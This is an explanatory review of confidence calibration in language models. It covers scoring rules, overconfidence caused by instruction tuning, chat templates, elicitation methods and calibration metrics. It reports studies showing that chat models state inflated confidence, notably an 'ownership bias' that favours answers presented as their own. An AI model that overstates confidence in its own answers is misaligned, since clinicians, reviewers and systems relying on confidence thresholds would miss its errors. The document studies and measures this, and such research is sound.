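# Confidence calibration in instruction-tuned language models and the bias toward their own answers

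## Calibration, instruction tuning and the chat template

A language model is calibrated if, at every confidence level, its confidence matches how often its answers are correct. For example, 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence should be correct. Developers build chat models from models whose probabilities are fairly reliable, but instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests, tends to make it overconfident. The conversation format adds to the problem, because a chat model assigns higher confidence to an answer that appears in the conversation as its own.

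### Calibration and overconfidence

If a weather forecaster gives an 80% chance of rain on 50 days and it rains on 40 of them, the forecasts are calibrated at that level. If it rains on only 30, the forecaster gave an 80% chance to something that happened 60% of the time. A set of forecasts is overconfident when its average confidence is higher than its accuracy.

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) uses the same comparison to separate a minimal requirement from a strict one. The minimal requirement is that the average forecast matches the share of rainy days. The strict one, taken from a 1982 paper by Dawid, is that for every forecast probability t, it rains on about a fraction t of the days with that forecast. A forecaster can meet the first requirement and fail the second because errors can cancel out. For example, if it rains on 50% of the days with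 a 70% forecast and on 30% of an equal number of days with a 10% forecast, the average forecast and the share of rainy days are both 40%, but each forecast is off by 20 percentage points.

Calibration is also separate from accuracy. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) points out that a model that gives 70% confidence to every answer and is right 70% of the time is perfectly calibrated. But its confidence can't be used to pick out the wrong answers. To be useful, confidence has to vary with the difficulty of the question as well as match accuracy on average. Calibration is also always measured over a set of answers to a particular kind of question, so a model may be well calibrated on trivia and poorly calibrated on mathematics.

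### Who relies on confidence figures

Confidence matters most where a person or a program sets a threshold on it. The simplest use is abstention, where the model answers only if its confidence is high enough. Kalai and colleagues propose writing this rule into test instructions. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points, where t is the threshold. At a threshold of 90% the penalty is 9 points, so an answer that is right with probability p earns p − 9(1 − p) on average, which is above zero only if p is more than 0.9. The rule works if the model is right 90% of the time when its confidence is 90%. A model that answers with 95% confidence but is right 80% of the time loses an average of 1 point per question.

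Other systems escalate low-confidence answers to a larger model or a human reviewer. *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs* (Yaldiz, Spiliopoulou et al., 2026) describes such systems, with content moderation and medical assistance among its examples. If a clinic sends every answer below 70% confidence to a doctor, but the assistant gives 95% to nearly everything, including its mistakes, the doctor will see almost none of those mistakes.

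Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense describe some less visible uses of confidence scores. A chain of AI agents can use them to decide whether to act, ask the user or stop. Researchers use one model to judge the output of another, or filter training data by confidence score, often without checking the scores. The two also looked through the public reports for nine recent model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found no calibration results in any. They offer this as an illustration and not a full survey, but it suggests that anyone who needs a trustworthy calibration figure will probably have to measure it themselves.

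### Base models and next-token prediction

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or parts of words. At each point it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. After "The capital of France is", most of the probability should fall on "Paris". A base model is one trained only to predict the next token, usually on a very large body of text, before any tuning for conversation.

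For some questions, these probabilities serve as a measure of confidence. If a multiple-choice question with four options ends with "Answer:", the next token is one of the four letters, and the probability of each letter is the model's confidence in that option.

Next-token training rewards honest probabilities because of the way it scores them. The penalty at each step, known as log loss or cross-entropy, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. Suppose that, across many questions that look alike to the model, option A is correct 60% of the time and option B the other 40%. If the model puts probability q on A and the rest on B, its average loss is

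−0.6 log q − 0.4 log(1 − q).

This is lowest when q is 0.6. A higher q lowers the loss a little each time A is correct and raises it much more each time B is. Statisticians call a score with this property a proper scoring rule. *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations* (2024) defines it as a score for which no forecast has a better expected value than the true probability.

Two further arguments extend the point from a single token to a whole model. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) considers a model that is 70% confident on a set of questions but right on 60% of them. Lowering its confidence on those questions would reduce its loss. If that correction is easy to learn, long training should already have made it, so no such "easy wins" should remain. Kalai and colleagues reach a similar result with calculus. They take every text to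 which the model gives more than a certain probability, multiply those probabilities by a common factor, and then rescale all the model's probabilities so that they still sum to 1. At a factor of 1, the loss changes at a rate equal to the gap between the total probability the model gives those texts and how often they occur. If there is a gap, some other factor lowers the loss, so training has not reached a minimum.

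Both arguments apply only to text that resembles the training data and to corrections that the model can easily learn. The probabilities also track what people write, true or not, so a base model can repeat a common misconception with high confidence. Still, the prediction holds up well for short answers. Nakkiran and colleagues tested models from about half a billion to 72 billion parameters on four sets of open-ended questions, and nearly all the base models, including the small ones, were well calibrated when they answered directly. Base models that first reasoned step by step were poorly calibrated on mathematics.

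### From base model to chat model

*From Tokens To Agents* (2026) explains that a base model treats an instruction as text to complete. A request for a recipe may produce a second request for a recipe, so developers train the model further to follow requests. Instruction tuning, in the broad sense, covers all of this further training, and the result is an instruction-tuned model. The training usually has three stages, although not every developer uses all of them.

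In supervised fine-tuning, the model trains on example conversations and learns to reproduce the replies. The loss is the same as in pretraining, as *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) explains, so it still favours calibrated probabilities. But the text is different, so the probabilities now move towards the frequencies in the example replies.

In **reinforcement learning from human preferences**, people compare replies, and developers use the comparisons to train a separate reward model that scores new replies. The language model then generates replies, and training makes the high-scoring ones more probable. Direct preference optimization, a common shortcut, skips the reward model and trains the language model directly on pairs of better and worse replies.

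**Reinforcement learning on checkable answers.** An automatic check sets the reward, for example by testing whether a mathematical answer matches the solution. The reward is usually 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) points out that this reward fails to distinguish a confident error from a cautious guess.

The earlier example shows how this changes the incentive. Option A is still correct 60% of the time, but the model now picks A with probability q and earns a point for a correct answer. Its average reward is 0.6q + 0.4(1 − q), which is highest at q = 1, when the model always picks A.

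| Probability on option A | Average log loss (lower is better) | Average right-or-wrong reward (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.693 | 0.500 |
| 0.60 | 0.673 | 0.520 |
| 0.70 | 0.696 | 0.540 |
| 0.90 | 0.984 | 0.580 |
| 0.99 | 1.848 | 0.598 |

The best policy under log loss is to put 60% on A, but under the reward it is to choose A every time, so the probability no longer reflects the 40% chance of error. Real training may stop well short of always choosing A. Some developers also add a penalty for moving too far from the starting model, though Yaldiz and colleagues omit it and describe omitting it as common practice. The theory of Nakkiran and colleagues gives no reason to expect calibration after reinforcement learning, but does not rule it out.

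Olmo 3, from the Allen Institute for AI, illustrates the full sequence well because the institute released the data and intermediate models from every stage. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports up to 5.9 trillion tokens of initial training, followed by two shorter phases that complete the base model. The chat versions then go through supervised fine-tuning, direct preference optimization and reinforcement learning on checkable answers. For the 32-billion-parameter model, base training took about 47 days and the later stages about 9. The developers deliberately included some instruction data in the second phase of base training, so "base" refers to the training task and does not guarantee that the model saw no chat text.

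### The chat template

Users see a conversation as separate messages, but the model receives it as one continuous sequence of tokens. Hugging Face's guide *Chat templates* explains that a chat is "still just a sequence of tokens", which a chat model continues as a base model would. The chat template is the fixed set of markers that turns the messages into this sequence. They label the text in user turns as the user's and the text in assistant turns as the model's.

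*Llama 3.1*, Meta's page on the prompt format for its Llama 3.1 models, gives a typical layout. The input opens with a start-of-text marker. Each message then begins with a header, a role name between two special markers, and closes with an end-of-turn marker. If the user asks for the capital of France, the raw text contains a "user" header, the question, an end-of-turn marker, and finally an "assistant" header. The text the model generates from there is the reply. The prompt for the base version is only the start marker followed by plain text.

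Templates differ even between models built from the same base. Hugging Face compares two chat models that both come from Mistral-7B. One wraps each user message in a pair of instruction tags and leaves the reply unlabelled, while the other puts a role label in front of every message. Using the wrong markers would sharply reduce performance. If the final assistant header is missing, a model may continue the user's message instead of answering it. *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) cites work suggesting that much of what chat tuning adds is concentrated at the template's tokens.

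The "assistant" is therefore a labelled region of the input, and whoever assembles the input decides what goes into it. In ordinary use, the software copies the model's earlier replies into that region before each new request, but the format does not require the text to come from the model. Anthropic tells developers in its Claude documentation that they may use "synthetic assistant messages" for earlier turns. Templates sometimes add text to the region too. Hugging Face's *The 4 Things Qwen-3’s Chat Template Teaches Us* shows an input in which the last assistant turn contains an empty reasoning block before the model has produced any tokens.

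Anthropic notes that certain Claude models reject a request that ends in a partly written assistant message. This restriction does not apply to a completed assistant turn followed by a new user turn, which is the arrangement an experimenter needs.

### One answer in two places

For example, an experimenter might ask a model which planet has the shortest year, with Venus, Mercury, Earth and Mars as options A to D, and then write in the wrong answer, "A". This is a supplied answer, meaning one that the model did not generate in the conversation.

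In the first version, the user turn contains the question and the four options, and the assistant turn contains "Answer: A". A second user turn asks how confident the model is, from 0% to 100%, that "your answer" is correct.

The second version has only one user turn. It contains the question, the options and "Answer: A", followed by a request for the model's confidence that "the answer" is correct.

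Both versions end with an open assistant header, after which the model generates a percentage. The question and supplied answer are the same, but the answer is on a different side of a role marker in each version, with small changes of wording to match. Venus is equally wrong in both, so a model that judged only the answer would give the same low percentage both times.

A language model shows ownership bias when it is more confident in an answer placed in the assistant turn than in the identical answer placed in the user turn. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) named the bias in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, where they found average differences of 16 to 27 percentage points across six open-weight models. However, they attribute poor calibration mainly to instruction tuning rather than to the chat template.

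## Getting a confidence figure from a model and scoring it

There are four common ways to get a confidence figure from a language model. The table shows them for a question about which planet has the shortest year, where option B is Mercury.

| Method | What the experimenter reads | Access needed |
|---|---|---|
| Answer-token probability | The probability of "B" after "Answer:" | Token probabilities |
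| P(True) | The probability of "true" after a question about whether B is correct | Token probabilities |
| Stated percentage | A number from 0% to 100% in the reply | Text only |
| Verbal scale | One of seven labels in the reply, from "very low" to "very high" | Text only |

Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense point out that a model's token probabilities can be well calibrated while its stated confidence is poorly calibrated, or the reverse.

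### Answer-token probability

A multiple-choice answer is usually a single letter, so its probability is that of one token. The probability of a longer answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities, which shrinks as the answer gets longer. If every token has a probability of 0.9, a four-token answer has a probability of 0.66 and an eight-token answer 0.43. Researchers often correct for this with the geometric mean, which for an answer of T tokens is the T-th root of the product. In this example, it is 0.9 for both answers.

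Software interfaces usually return log probabilities, or "logprobs". Google's *Unlock Gemini's reasoning* defines a logprob as the natural logarithm of the probability the model assigned to a token, so a logprob of −0.105 means a probability of 0.90.

Anyone who runs an open-weight model can read these numbers directly, but only some commercial models return them. *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification* (Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé, 2026) lists OpenAI, Claude and Bedrock among the interfaces that do not. A user on OpenAI's developer forum quotes the error message "logprobs are not supported with reasoning models" in the thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*. Google's guide uses Gemini 2.5 Flash, but a user reports that two newer models return none, in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*.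 Access can also disappear without notice. The user who started the thread *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?* got an error from two preview models on which the feature had worked until that day.

Even with full access, the probability applies to one string of tokens, and the same answer can be worded in many ways. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, give the example of "Washington" and "George Washington, the first US president". A model may give an answer a high total probability but split it among several phrasings, so a low figure for one phrasing can reflect uncertainty about wording. To avoid this, Kadavath and colleagues showed the model lettered options and read the probability of the letter.

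Chat models often open a reply with a word such as "Certainly" or "Sure", so the first token may not be part of the answer. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues therefore write "Answer:" at the start of the assistant turn and read the probabilities of the four letters that could follow.

### P(True)

P(True) is the probability a model assigns to a given answer being correct. Kadavath and colleagues put a question and a proposed answer in the prompt, then asked whether the answer was "(A) True" or "(B) False". The probability of "(A)" is the confidence figure. It comes from a single label however long the answer is, which largely avoids the problem of phrasing. But the method still requires token probabilities, and it takes a second request to the model.

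The team tested models of up to 52 billion parameters, mostly not tuned for conversation, on trivia, arithmetic, story completion and programming. For the largest model, answers with a P(True) above 0.5 were far more likely to be correct than its answers overall.

Calibration was poor when the prompt contained no worked examples, with most confidence values close to 50%. Adding 20 examples improved calibration and, to a lesser extent, the model's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. Showing the model five of its own sampled answers before it judged one of them also helped, but less for long answers such as computer programs.

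Models of every size judged answers from smaller models more accurately. Kadavath and colleagues suggest that a model's own answers may lie close to the boundary between what it treats as valid and invalid, or that the model may be overconfident about them. Their prompts did not label who had written the proposed answer, whereas a chat template does.

### A stated percentage

The simplest method is to ask the model for a number, which works with any model that returns text. In *ConfidenceBench*, ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026) ask for an answer letter and a probability from 0 to 100 in a fixed format. Some replies contain no usable answer, often because the model has refused. The team counts each of these as a random answer with 25% confidence, because leaving them out would make a model that refuses the hardest questions look better than it is.

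The main weakness of asking models for a confidence number is that they use very few of the available numbers. Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, asked six models for confidence from 0 to 100. Each model's three most common numbers made up 78% to 92% of its replies. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave exactly 100 on 68% of questions and was right on 79% of those. GPT-5.2 gave 95 most often and was right 85% of the time when it did.

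When a model reports only a few distinct confidence values, users have few thresholds to choose from. Merdjanovska and colleagues had Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model, classify short texts by sentiment. It used only eight confidence values, and more than half of its replies gave exactly 95%. A user who rejected the least confident 23.6% of answers would get 97.9% accuracy on the rest. If the user needed 98%, the next available threshold would reject 39.7% of answers.

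A coarser confidence scale helps a little. Dai and Wang found that a scale from 0 to 20 separated right answers from wrong ones better than a scale from 0 to 100 in all seven models they tested. They measured this with a ratio that is 1 when confidence captures all the information implied by the model's performance on the task. For GPT-5.2, the ratio rose from 0.92 to 0.95. Changing the range did not have the same effect. On a scale from 60 to 100, the models still gave numbers near the top.

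Merdjanovska and colleagues instead calculate confidence from the probabilities of the digits. For example, a model that writes "95" might have given the first digit a 60% chance of being 9, a 30% chance of being 8 and a 10% chance of being 7. That digit averages 8.5, which contributes 85 because it is in the tens place. If the second digit had an 80% chance of being 5 and a 20% chance of being 0, it adds an average of 4, so the confidence is 89%. On the sentiment task, this method produced 630 different values instead of eight, and the user could reach 98% accuracy by rejecting 28.1% of answers. However, it needs token probabilities, so it can't be used when only the model's text is available.

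### A verbal scale

The model can also choose a label. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues use seven and space them evenly between 0 and 1:

| Label | Very low | Low | Somewhat low | Medium | Somewhat high | High | Very high |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value | 0.00 | 0.17 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.83 | 1.00 |

This method requires only text access. The team also had token probabilities, so it took the label with the highest probability. Each extra token lowers a label's probability, which puts longer labels at a disadvantage. To correct for this, the team subtracted each label's log probability in a neutral prompt without the question.

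The method's weak point is the conversion of labels to numbers. The prompt lists the labels without their numeric values, such as 0.83 for "high". If the answers the model labels "high" are right 70% of the time, the score will show 13 percentage points of overconfidence, some or all of which may come from the conversion. "Very high" means 100% in the scoring, so even one wrong answer with that label counts as overconfidence. A model that replies with a percentage can avoid this by giving 95%.

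### Reliability diagrams and ECE

To score any of these methods, an experimenter needs a list of judgements, each with a confidence between 0 and 1 and an outcome of 1 if the answer was right or 0 if it was wrong.

Suppose a model gives its confidence in every option of five four-option questions. That makes 20 judgements, and five of the options are correct.

| Confidence | Judgements | Right | Accuracy |
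|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 4 | 0.4 |
| 0.2 | 10 | 1 | 0.1 |

A reliability diagram plots confidence on the horizontal axis and accuracy on the vertical axis. A calibrated model's points lie on the diagonal. The two points in this example, (0.9, 0.4) and (0.2, 0.1), are both below the diagonal, so the model is overconfident at both confidence levels.

Expected calibration error, or ECE, reduces the diagram to one number. The experimenter sorts the judgements into groups with similar confidence, called bins, and averages the gaps between confidence and accuracy, giving more weight to larger bins:

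ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |acc_b − conf_b|

Here N is the number of judgements, n_b is the number in bin b, and acc_b and conf_b are the average accuracy and confidence in that bin. For the example,

ECE = (10/20) × |0.4 − 0.9| + (10/20) × |0.1 − 0.2| = 0.25 + 0.05 = 0.30.

ECE depends on how the forecasts are binned. The weather forecaster described earlier has 70% and 10% forecasts that are off by 20 percentage points in opposite directions. The ECE is 0.20 if the two kinds of forecast go in separate bins, but zero if they share one, because the errors cancel.

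Ten bins of equal width are common, although Kadavath and colleagues put an equal number of predictions in each bin. Dai and Wang warn that when a model uses only two or three confidence values for nearly all its answers, most equal-width bins are sparse or empty and the estimate becomes unreliable.

### The Brier score

The Brier score needs no bins. It is the average squared difference between confidence and outcome:

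Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (c_i − y_i)²

where c_i is the confidence of judgement i and y_i is its outcome. In the example, each right answer at 0.9 contributes 0.01 and each wrong one 0.81. At 0.2, each right answer contributes 0.64 and each wrong one 0.04. So the score is

(4 × 0.01 + 6 × 0.81 + 1 × 0.64 + 9 × 0.04) / 20 = 5.90 / 20 = 0.295.

Like log loss, the Brier score is a proper scoring rule. If an answer is right with probability p and the model gives confidence c, the expected score is

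p(1 − c)² + (1 − p)c² = (c − p)² + p(1 − p).

The first term on the right is the penalty for miscalibration, and it is zero when c equals p. The second is the uncertainty that remains even then. In the example, the judgements at 0.9 confidence have an average score of 0.25 + 0.24 = 0.49, and those at 0.2 have an average of 0.01 + 0.09 = 0.10. The mean of the two is again 0.295.

ffrench-Constant and colleagues used the Brier score to compare the stated confidence of 15 commercial models on 200 unpublished questions. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview did best, with 0.103. A person with internet access and one minute per question scored 0.105. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite scored 0.367, and five of the 15 models did worse than the 0.1875 expected from random guesses with a constant confidence of 25%. Stated confidence can therefore be quite good in a recent model, but a recent release date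 is no guarantee of it.

### AUROC

AUROC depends only on the order of the confidence figures. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with a tie counting as half. A score of 1 means every right answer ranks above every wrong one, and 0.5 is no better than guessing.

In the example there are 5 right and 15 wrong answers, which makes 75 pairs:

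- In 36 pairs, the right answer has 0.9 and the wrong one has 0.2. These count in full.
- In 33 pairs, both answers have the same confidence. These count as 16.5.
- In 6 pairs, the right answer has 0.2 and the wrong one has 0.9. These count as zero.

The AUROC is 52.5 / 75 = 0.70.

If the experimenter replaces every 0.9 with 0.4 and every 0.2 with 0.1, the ECE falls from 0.30 to zero and the Brier score falls to 0.165. The AUROC is still 0.70 because the order has not changed. The new figures match the model's accuracy on average, but they are no better for picking out the wrong answers.

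Other ranking scores need care when confidence clusters on a few values. One is the area under a curve of accuracy against the share of answers rejected. Merdjanovska and colleagues calculated it for five methods, including repeating each question four times and counting how often the answers agree. This agreement method ranked first when they joined the points on the curve with straight lines, but last when they drew steps, which reflect the thresholds a user can set.

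All of these scores compare confidence with correctness. *Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026) proposes also checking that confidence stays the same when a question or answer changes only in wording, and that it changes when the meaning of the answer does.

### Scoring the chosen answer or all four options

For a multiple-choice question, an experimenter can score the model's confidence in only the answer it chose or in every option. The two approaches can give very different results for the same model.

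Suppose a model assigns a probability of 0.91 to its chosen option and 0.03 to each of the other three, and its choice is right 70% of the time. In the other 30% of cases, the correct answer is equally likely to be any of the other three options, so each of them is right 10% of the time overall.

| Score | Chosen answer only | All four options |
|---|---|---|
| ECE | 0.210 | 0.105 |
| Brier score | 0.254 | 0.135 |
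| AUROC | 0.50 | 0.80 |

Scoring all four options halves the ECE, because the three unchosen options have smaller errors and make up most of the judgements. It also raises the AUROC from 0.50 to 0.80. The chosen answers all have a confidence of 0.91, so confidence can't separate the right ones from the wrong ones, but the AUROC across all the options also counts the model's ranking of its choice above the alternatives.

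When all four options are scored, average confidence always equals average accuracy. Both are 25%, because the four probabilities sum to 1 and one option in four is correct. The model in this example is overconfident in its choices and underconfident in the other options, but only a score calculated separately at each confidence level will show this.

When the experimenter asks about each option in a separate request, the model's confidence figures need not sum to 100%. In the earlier example of 20 judgements, they sum to 220% per question. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found average totals above 100% with every method they tried, and as high as about 315%.

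Published studies use both approaches. ffrench-Constant and colleagues score only the chosen answer, while Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues score all four options because they also want to know whether confidence falls when the answer is wrong. Kadavath and colleagues include all predictions in their calibration charts but only the most likely one in their ECE. The score for the chosen answer is the relevant one for someone deciding whether to act on a model's answer.

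### Stated confidence compared with token probabilities

In *Just Ask for Calibration* (2023), Tian, Mitchell and colleagues tested models tuned on human feedback, including ChatGPT, GPT-4 and Claude, on questions about trivia, science and common misconceptions. The models' stated confidence was typically better calibrated than their probabilities, and often had about half the ECE. The result encouraged researchers to ask chat models to state their confidence as a number.

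The probabilities in that comparison were estimates. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (Kim and Kang, 2026) notes that the 2023 team had no access to per-token probabilities, so it sampled ten answers and counted how often each one appeared.

Later comparisons of stated confidence and token probabilities have produced conflicting results. According to Kim and Kang, a 2024 study by Ni and colleagues found token probabilities better for less common questions. In *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence* (2026), the two methods had about the same ECE on a multiple-choice test in English, but in African languages the ECE was 0.561 for stated confidence and 0.429 for token probabilities. Stated confidence also ranked answers less well in both English and the African languages. Merdjanovska and colleagues found that stated confidence did better on four classification tasks with Qwen3-32B, with a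 lower ECE (0.235 against 0.283) and a higher AUROC (0.661 against 0.623).

Kim and Kang show that some of this disagreement may come from how researchers measure token probability. They tested five open instruction-tuned models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, from the Llama, Mistral, Qwen and Ministral families, on questions from TriviaQA, SciQ, TruthfulQA and MMLU. Each of the 20 combinations of model and dataset had 734 to 1,155 questions.

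Each model first answered the questions under the 2023 team's prompt, which asks for a short guess and the probability that the guess is correct. Kim and Kang then kept the answer, its stated confidence and its correctness label fixed. They changed only the text before the answer and measured the answer's probability again, as the geometric mean of its token probabilities.

| Text in the user turn | Word before the answer | Mean token probability | AUROC |
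|---|---|---|---|
| Question | "Answer:", at the end of the user turn | 0.149 | 0.568 |
| Question | "Answer:", at the start of the assistant turn | 0.185 | 0.549 |
| Question and an instruction to give only a short guess | "Answer:", at the start of the assistant turn | 0.562 | 0.722 |
| The prompt that produced the answer | "Guess:", at the start of the assistant turn | 0.732 | 0.757 |

The same answers had an average probability of 0.149 after a plain question and 0.732 after the prompt that had produced them. Their ranking also changed, with a higher AUROC under the original prompt in all 20 combinations, so a change of scale alone cannot explain the difference.

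Most of the change came from the instruction. Moving "Answer:" from one turn to the other had little effect, while asking for a short guess raised the average probability from 0.185 to 0.562. The request for a probability hardly affected ranking, and the original prompt gave an AUROC of 0.759 without it. Kim and Kang caution that the effect of each change depends on the order in which the changes are made, so these numbers are not fixed shares of the total.

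This is not evidence against ownership bias, because the answer was always in the assistant turn and only the word before it moved.

The phrasing problem is probably part of the explanation. After a plain question, the model could begin a full sentence or a longer explanation, and an instruction to be brief rules out many of these openings. In a multiple-choice version, where both prompts asked for a single letter, the change in context made little difference to ECE comparisons for any of the five models except Qwen3.5-9B.

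Selection also contributes, because the models always chose the most probable next token, so an answer tends to have a high probability under the prompt that produced it. Kim and Kang checked this with a second set of answers from the short-guess prompt. Under the original prompt, the original answers had token probabilities 0.187 higher on average than the second set. After a plain question, the two sets had almost equal probabilities.

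Whether stated confidence or token probability looks better can depend on the context. Stated confidence had an average AUROC of 0.702, which is higher than that of token probability after a plain question (0.568) but lower than that of token probability under the original prompt (0.757). The better method changed with the context in 8 of the 20 combinations by AUROC and in 8 by ECE, counting only changes that the 95% confidence intervals support.

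Average ECE does not show whether confidence is too high or too low. For token probability, it was 0.309 after a plain question and 0.308 under the original prompt, even though the errors changed direction. The average probability was below accuracy in 18 of the 20 combinations after the plain question, and above accuracy in all 20 under the original prompt.

Models with up to 72 billion parameters showed the same pattern. The pattern was weaker in base models, where AUROC rose in only 9 of 20 combinations. The experiments cover short English answers from open models that did not reason before answering, so the size of the effect in the largest commercial models is unknown. Even so, the 2023 result no longer supports a general rule that stated confidence is better for chat models.

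### What to report with a confidence figure

Kim and Kang also reviewed 12 published comparisons, which between them used 15 ways of getting a probability from a model. For four of the 15, the published description did not fully state the context of the measurement. Their checklist asks researchers to report:

- the prompt and settings that produced the answer
- that the token probability and the right-or-wrong label both refer to the model's own answer, and not to the reference answer in the dataset
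- the full prompt used to read the token probability, including the chat template, and where the answer starts
- how they combined the probabilities of several tokens
- the rule for marking an answer right, and the answer format
- a ranking score such as AUROC as well as ECE
- the type of ECE and its bins
- uncertainty intervals for any difference between methods
- the source and exact wording of any supplied answer, because stated confidence depends on how the answer is written.

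The grading rule can matter more than the choice of calibration estimator. Replacing ten-bin ECE with another estimator changed the difference between stated confidence and token probability by 0.027 or less on average. Counting only exact matches with the reference as correct changed it by 0.181 when the token probability came from a plain question, but by only 0.005 under the original prompt.

No context for reading a token probability is neutral, so Kim and Kang advise choosing the context according to how the figure will be used. A system that uses confidence to decide whether to show its own answer should read the probability under the prompt that produced that answer. Any threshold or correction should come from the same prompt. When they used one standard method to fit a correction in one context and applied it in the other, the Brier score was on average 0.12 to 0.15 worse than with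 a correction fitted in the context where it was applied.

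## Separating the effect of tuning from the effect of the template

Instruction tuning changes a model's weights, while the chat template changes only the text the model receives. Developers usually introduce the two together, so when a chat model is less well calibrated than its base model, either could be the cause.

### Early before-and-after comparisons

In 2022, Kadavath and colleagues found that large base models could be well calibrated on multiple-choice questions, but that this depended on the prompt. Calibration was better when each option had a letter and when the prompt included five worked examples. It was worse when "none of the above" replaced the last option.

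In a quick experiment, Kadavath and colleagues also tested a model trained from the same base models with reinforcement learning from human preferences. It appeared very miscalibrated, but adjusting the temperature largely fixed the problem on three different tests. A temperature of T raises each probability to the power 1/T and then rescales the results to sum to 1, so a value above 1 makes the probabilities less extreme. At the temperature they used, 2.5, a model that gave 0.91 to one option and 0.03 to each of the other three would give 0.57 and 0.14. The order of the options stays the same, so the tuned model's probabilities still contained useful information but were too extreme. They warned that heavier reinforcement learning might cause distortions that a temperature can't repair.

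OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) plots GPT-4's calibration before and after post-training, OpenAI's term for the tuning stages. Both plots use the same subset of MMLU, a test with four-option questions from 57 subjects, and confidence is the probability the model assigns to each of the letters A to D. OpenAI describes the model before post-training as "highly calibrated" and concludes that post-training significantly harmed calibration. The caption doesn't include the prompt for either model.

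These comparisons show that calibration got worse between the base model and the finished chat model, but they don't identify the cause, because the prompt format may have changed along with the weights. According to Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues, all earlier work had tested instruction-tuned models only in the chat format. The format was a plausible cause, since changing the prompt alone can affect a base model's calibration.

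An earlier attempt at this problem, *Investigating Uncertainty Calibration of Aligned Language Models under the Multiple-Choice Setting* (2023), distinguishes uncertainty about the answer from uncertainty about how to begin the reply. For example, a model might open with "Let's think step by step" 40% of the time, with "B" 54% of the time and with each of the other three letters 2% of the time. The probability of "B" is then 0.54 overall, but 0.90 among replies that open with a letter. Tuning could change either figure. This distinction helps to interpret a token probability, but it does not separate the effect of the weights from the effect of the template.

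### Three versions of each model

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues separated the two by testing three versions of each model on MMLU:

- the base model with a plain-text prompt
- the instruction-tuned model with the same plain-text prompt
- the instruction-tuned model with its chat template.

The plain prompt contains a line introducing a multiple-choice question, then the question, the options and "Answer:". The chat version puts the question and options in the user turn and "Answer:" in the assistant turn. In both, confidence is the probability the model assigns to each answer letter.

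The first two versions differ only in their weights, so the gap between them is the effect of tuning. The last two have the same weights, so the gap between them is the effect of the template and a small change in the introductory line. *As a Language Model* (2026) uses the same approach to study how models refer to themselves, and defends it as a legitimate way to separate the effects of weights and format.

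The experiment did not include a fourth version, a base model with a chat template, so it can't show whether the template would harm calibration in a model that had never learned to use it.

The six models were Llama 3.1 (8 and 70 billion parameters), Qwen3 (4 and 30 billion) and Gemma 3 (4 and 27 billion). The table gives the ECE from answer-token probabilities for three of them and the average for all six. The last column gives the template's share of the total rise in ECE, calculated from the published figures.

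| Model | Base | Tuned, no template | Tuned, with template | Template's share of the rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.057 | 0.080 | 0.109 | 57% |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.043 | 0.240 | 0.242 | 1% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.062 | 0.384 | 0.421 | 11% |
| Average of six | 0.062 | 0.193 | 0.220 | 17% |

On average, tuning added 0.131 to the ECE and the template added another 0.027, so tuning accounts for about 83% of the rise. Calibration got worse even though tuning raised average accuracy by 3.7 percentage points and the template raised it by another 1.1.

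The share of the rise caused by tuning varies widely between model families. Tuning caused at least three-quarters of the rise in both Qwen3 models and both Gemma 3 models, but the template caused 49% of it in the smaller Llama model and 57% in the larger one. Gemma 3 4B had by far the largest rise, which increases tuning's share of the average. The published figures have no uncertainty intervals, so a difference as small as the 0.002 that the template added for Qwen3 4B may be noise.

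The paper describes these Brier scores as covering all four options, but their values fit scores for the chosen answer only. With the template, Gemma 3 4B was right on 58.1% of questions and had a Brier score of 0.416. At that accuracy, a Brier score averaged over all four options can't be higher than 0.36. A model that was completely certain of every choice would score 0.419 on its chosen answers alone, which is close to the published figure. The comparison between versions still holds if the team scored all three in the same way, but the figures are probably not comparable with scores that cover every option.

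### The same test with elicited confidence

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues then repeated the comparison with three methods that ask the model directly: P(True), a stated percentage and a verbal scale. They supplied each of the four options in turn and asked how likely it was to be correct. Since three of every four supplied answers are wrong, a model that always gave 100% would have an ECE of 0.75.

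| Average ECE | Base | Tuned, no template | Tuned, with template |
|---|---|---|---|
| P(True) | 0.096 | 0.272 | 0.288 |
| Stated percentage | 0.393 | 0.548 | 0.608 |
| Verbal scale | 0.340 | 0.453 | 0.501 |

Tuning again had the larger effect on average. With the plain prompt, the tuned model had a higher ECE than the base model in all 18 combinations of model and method.

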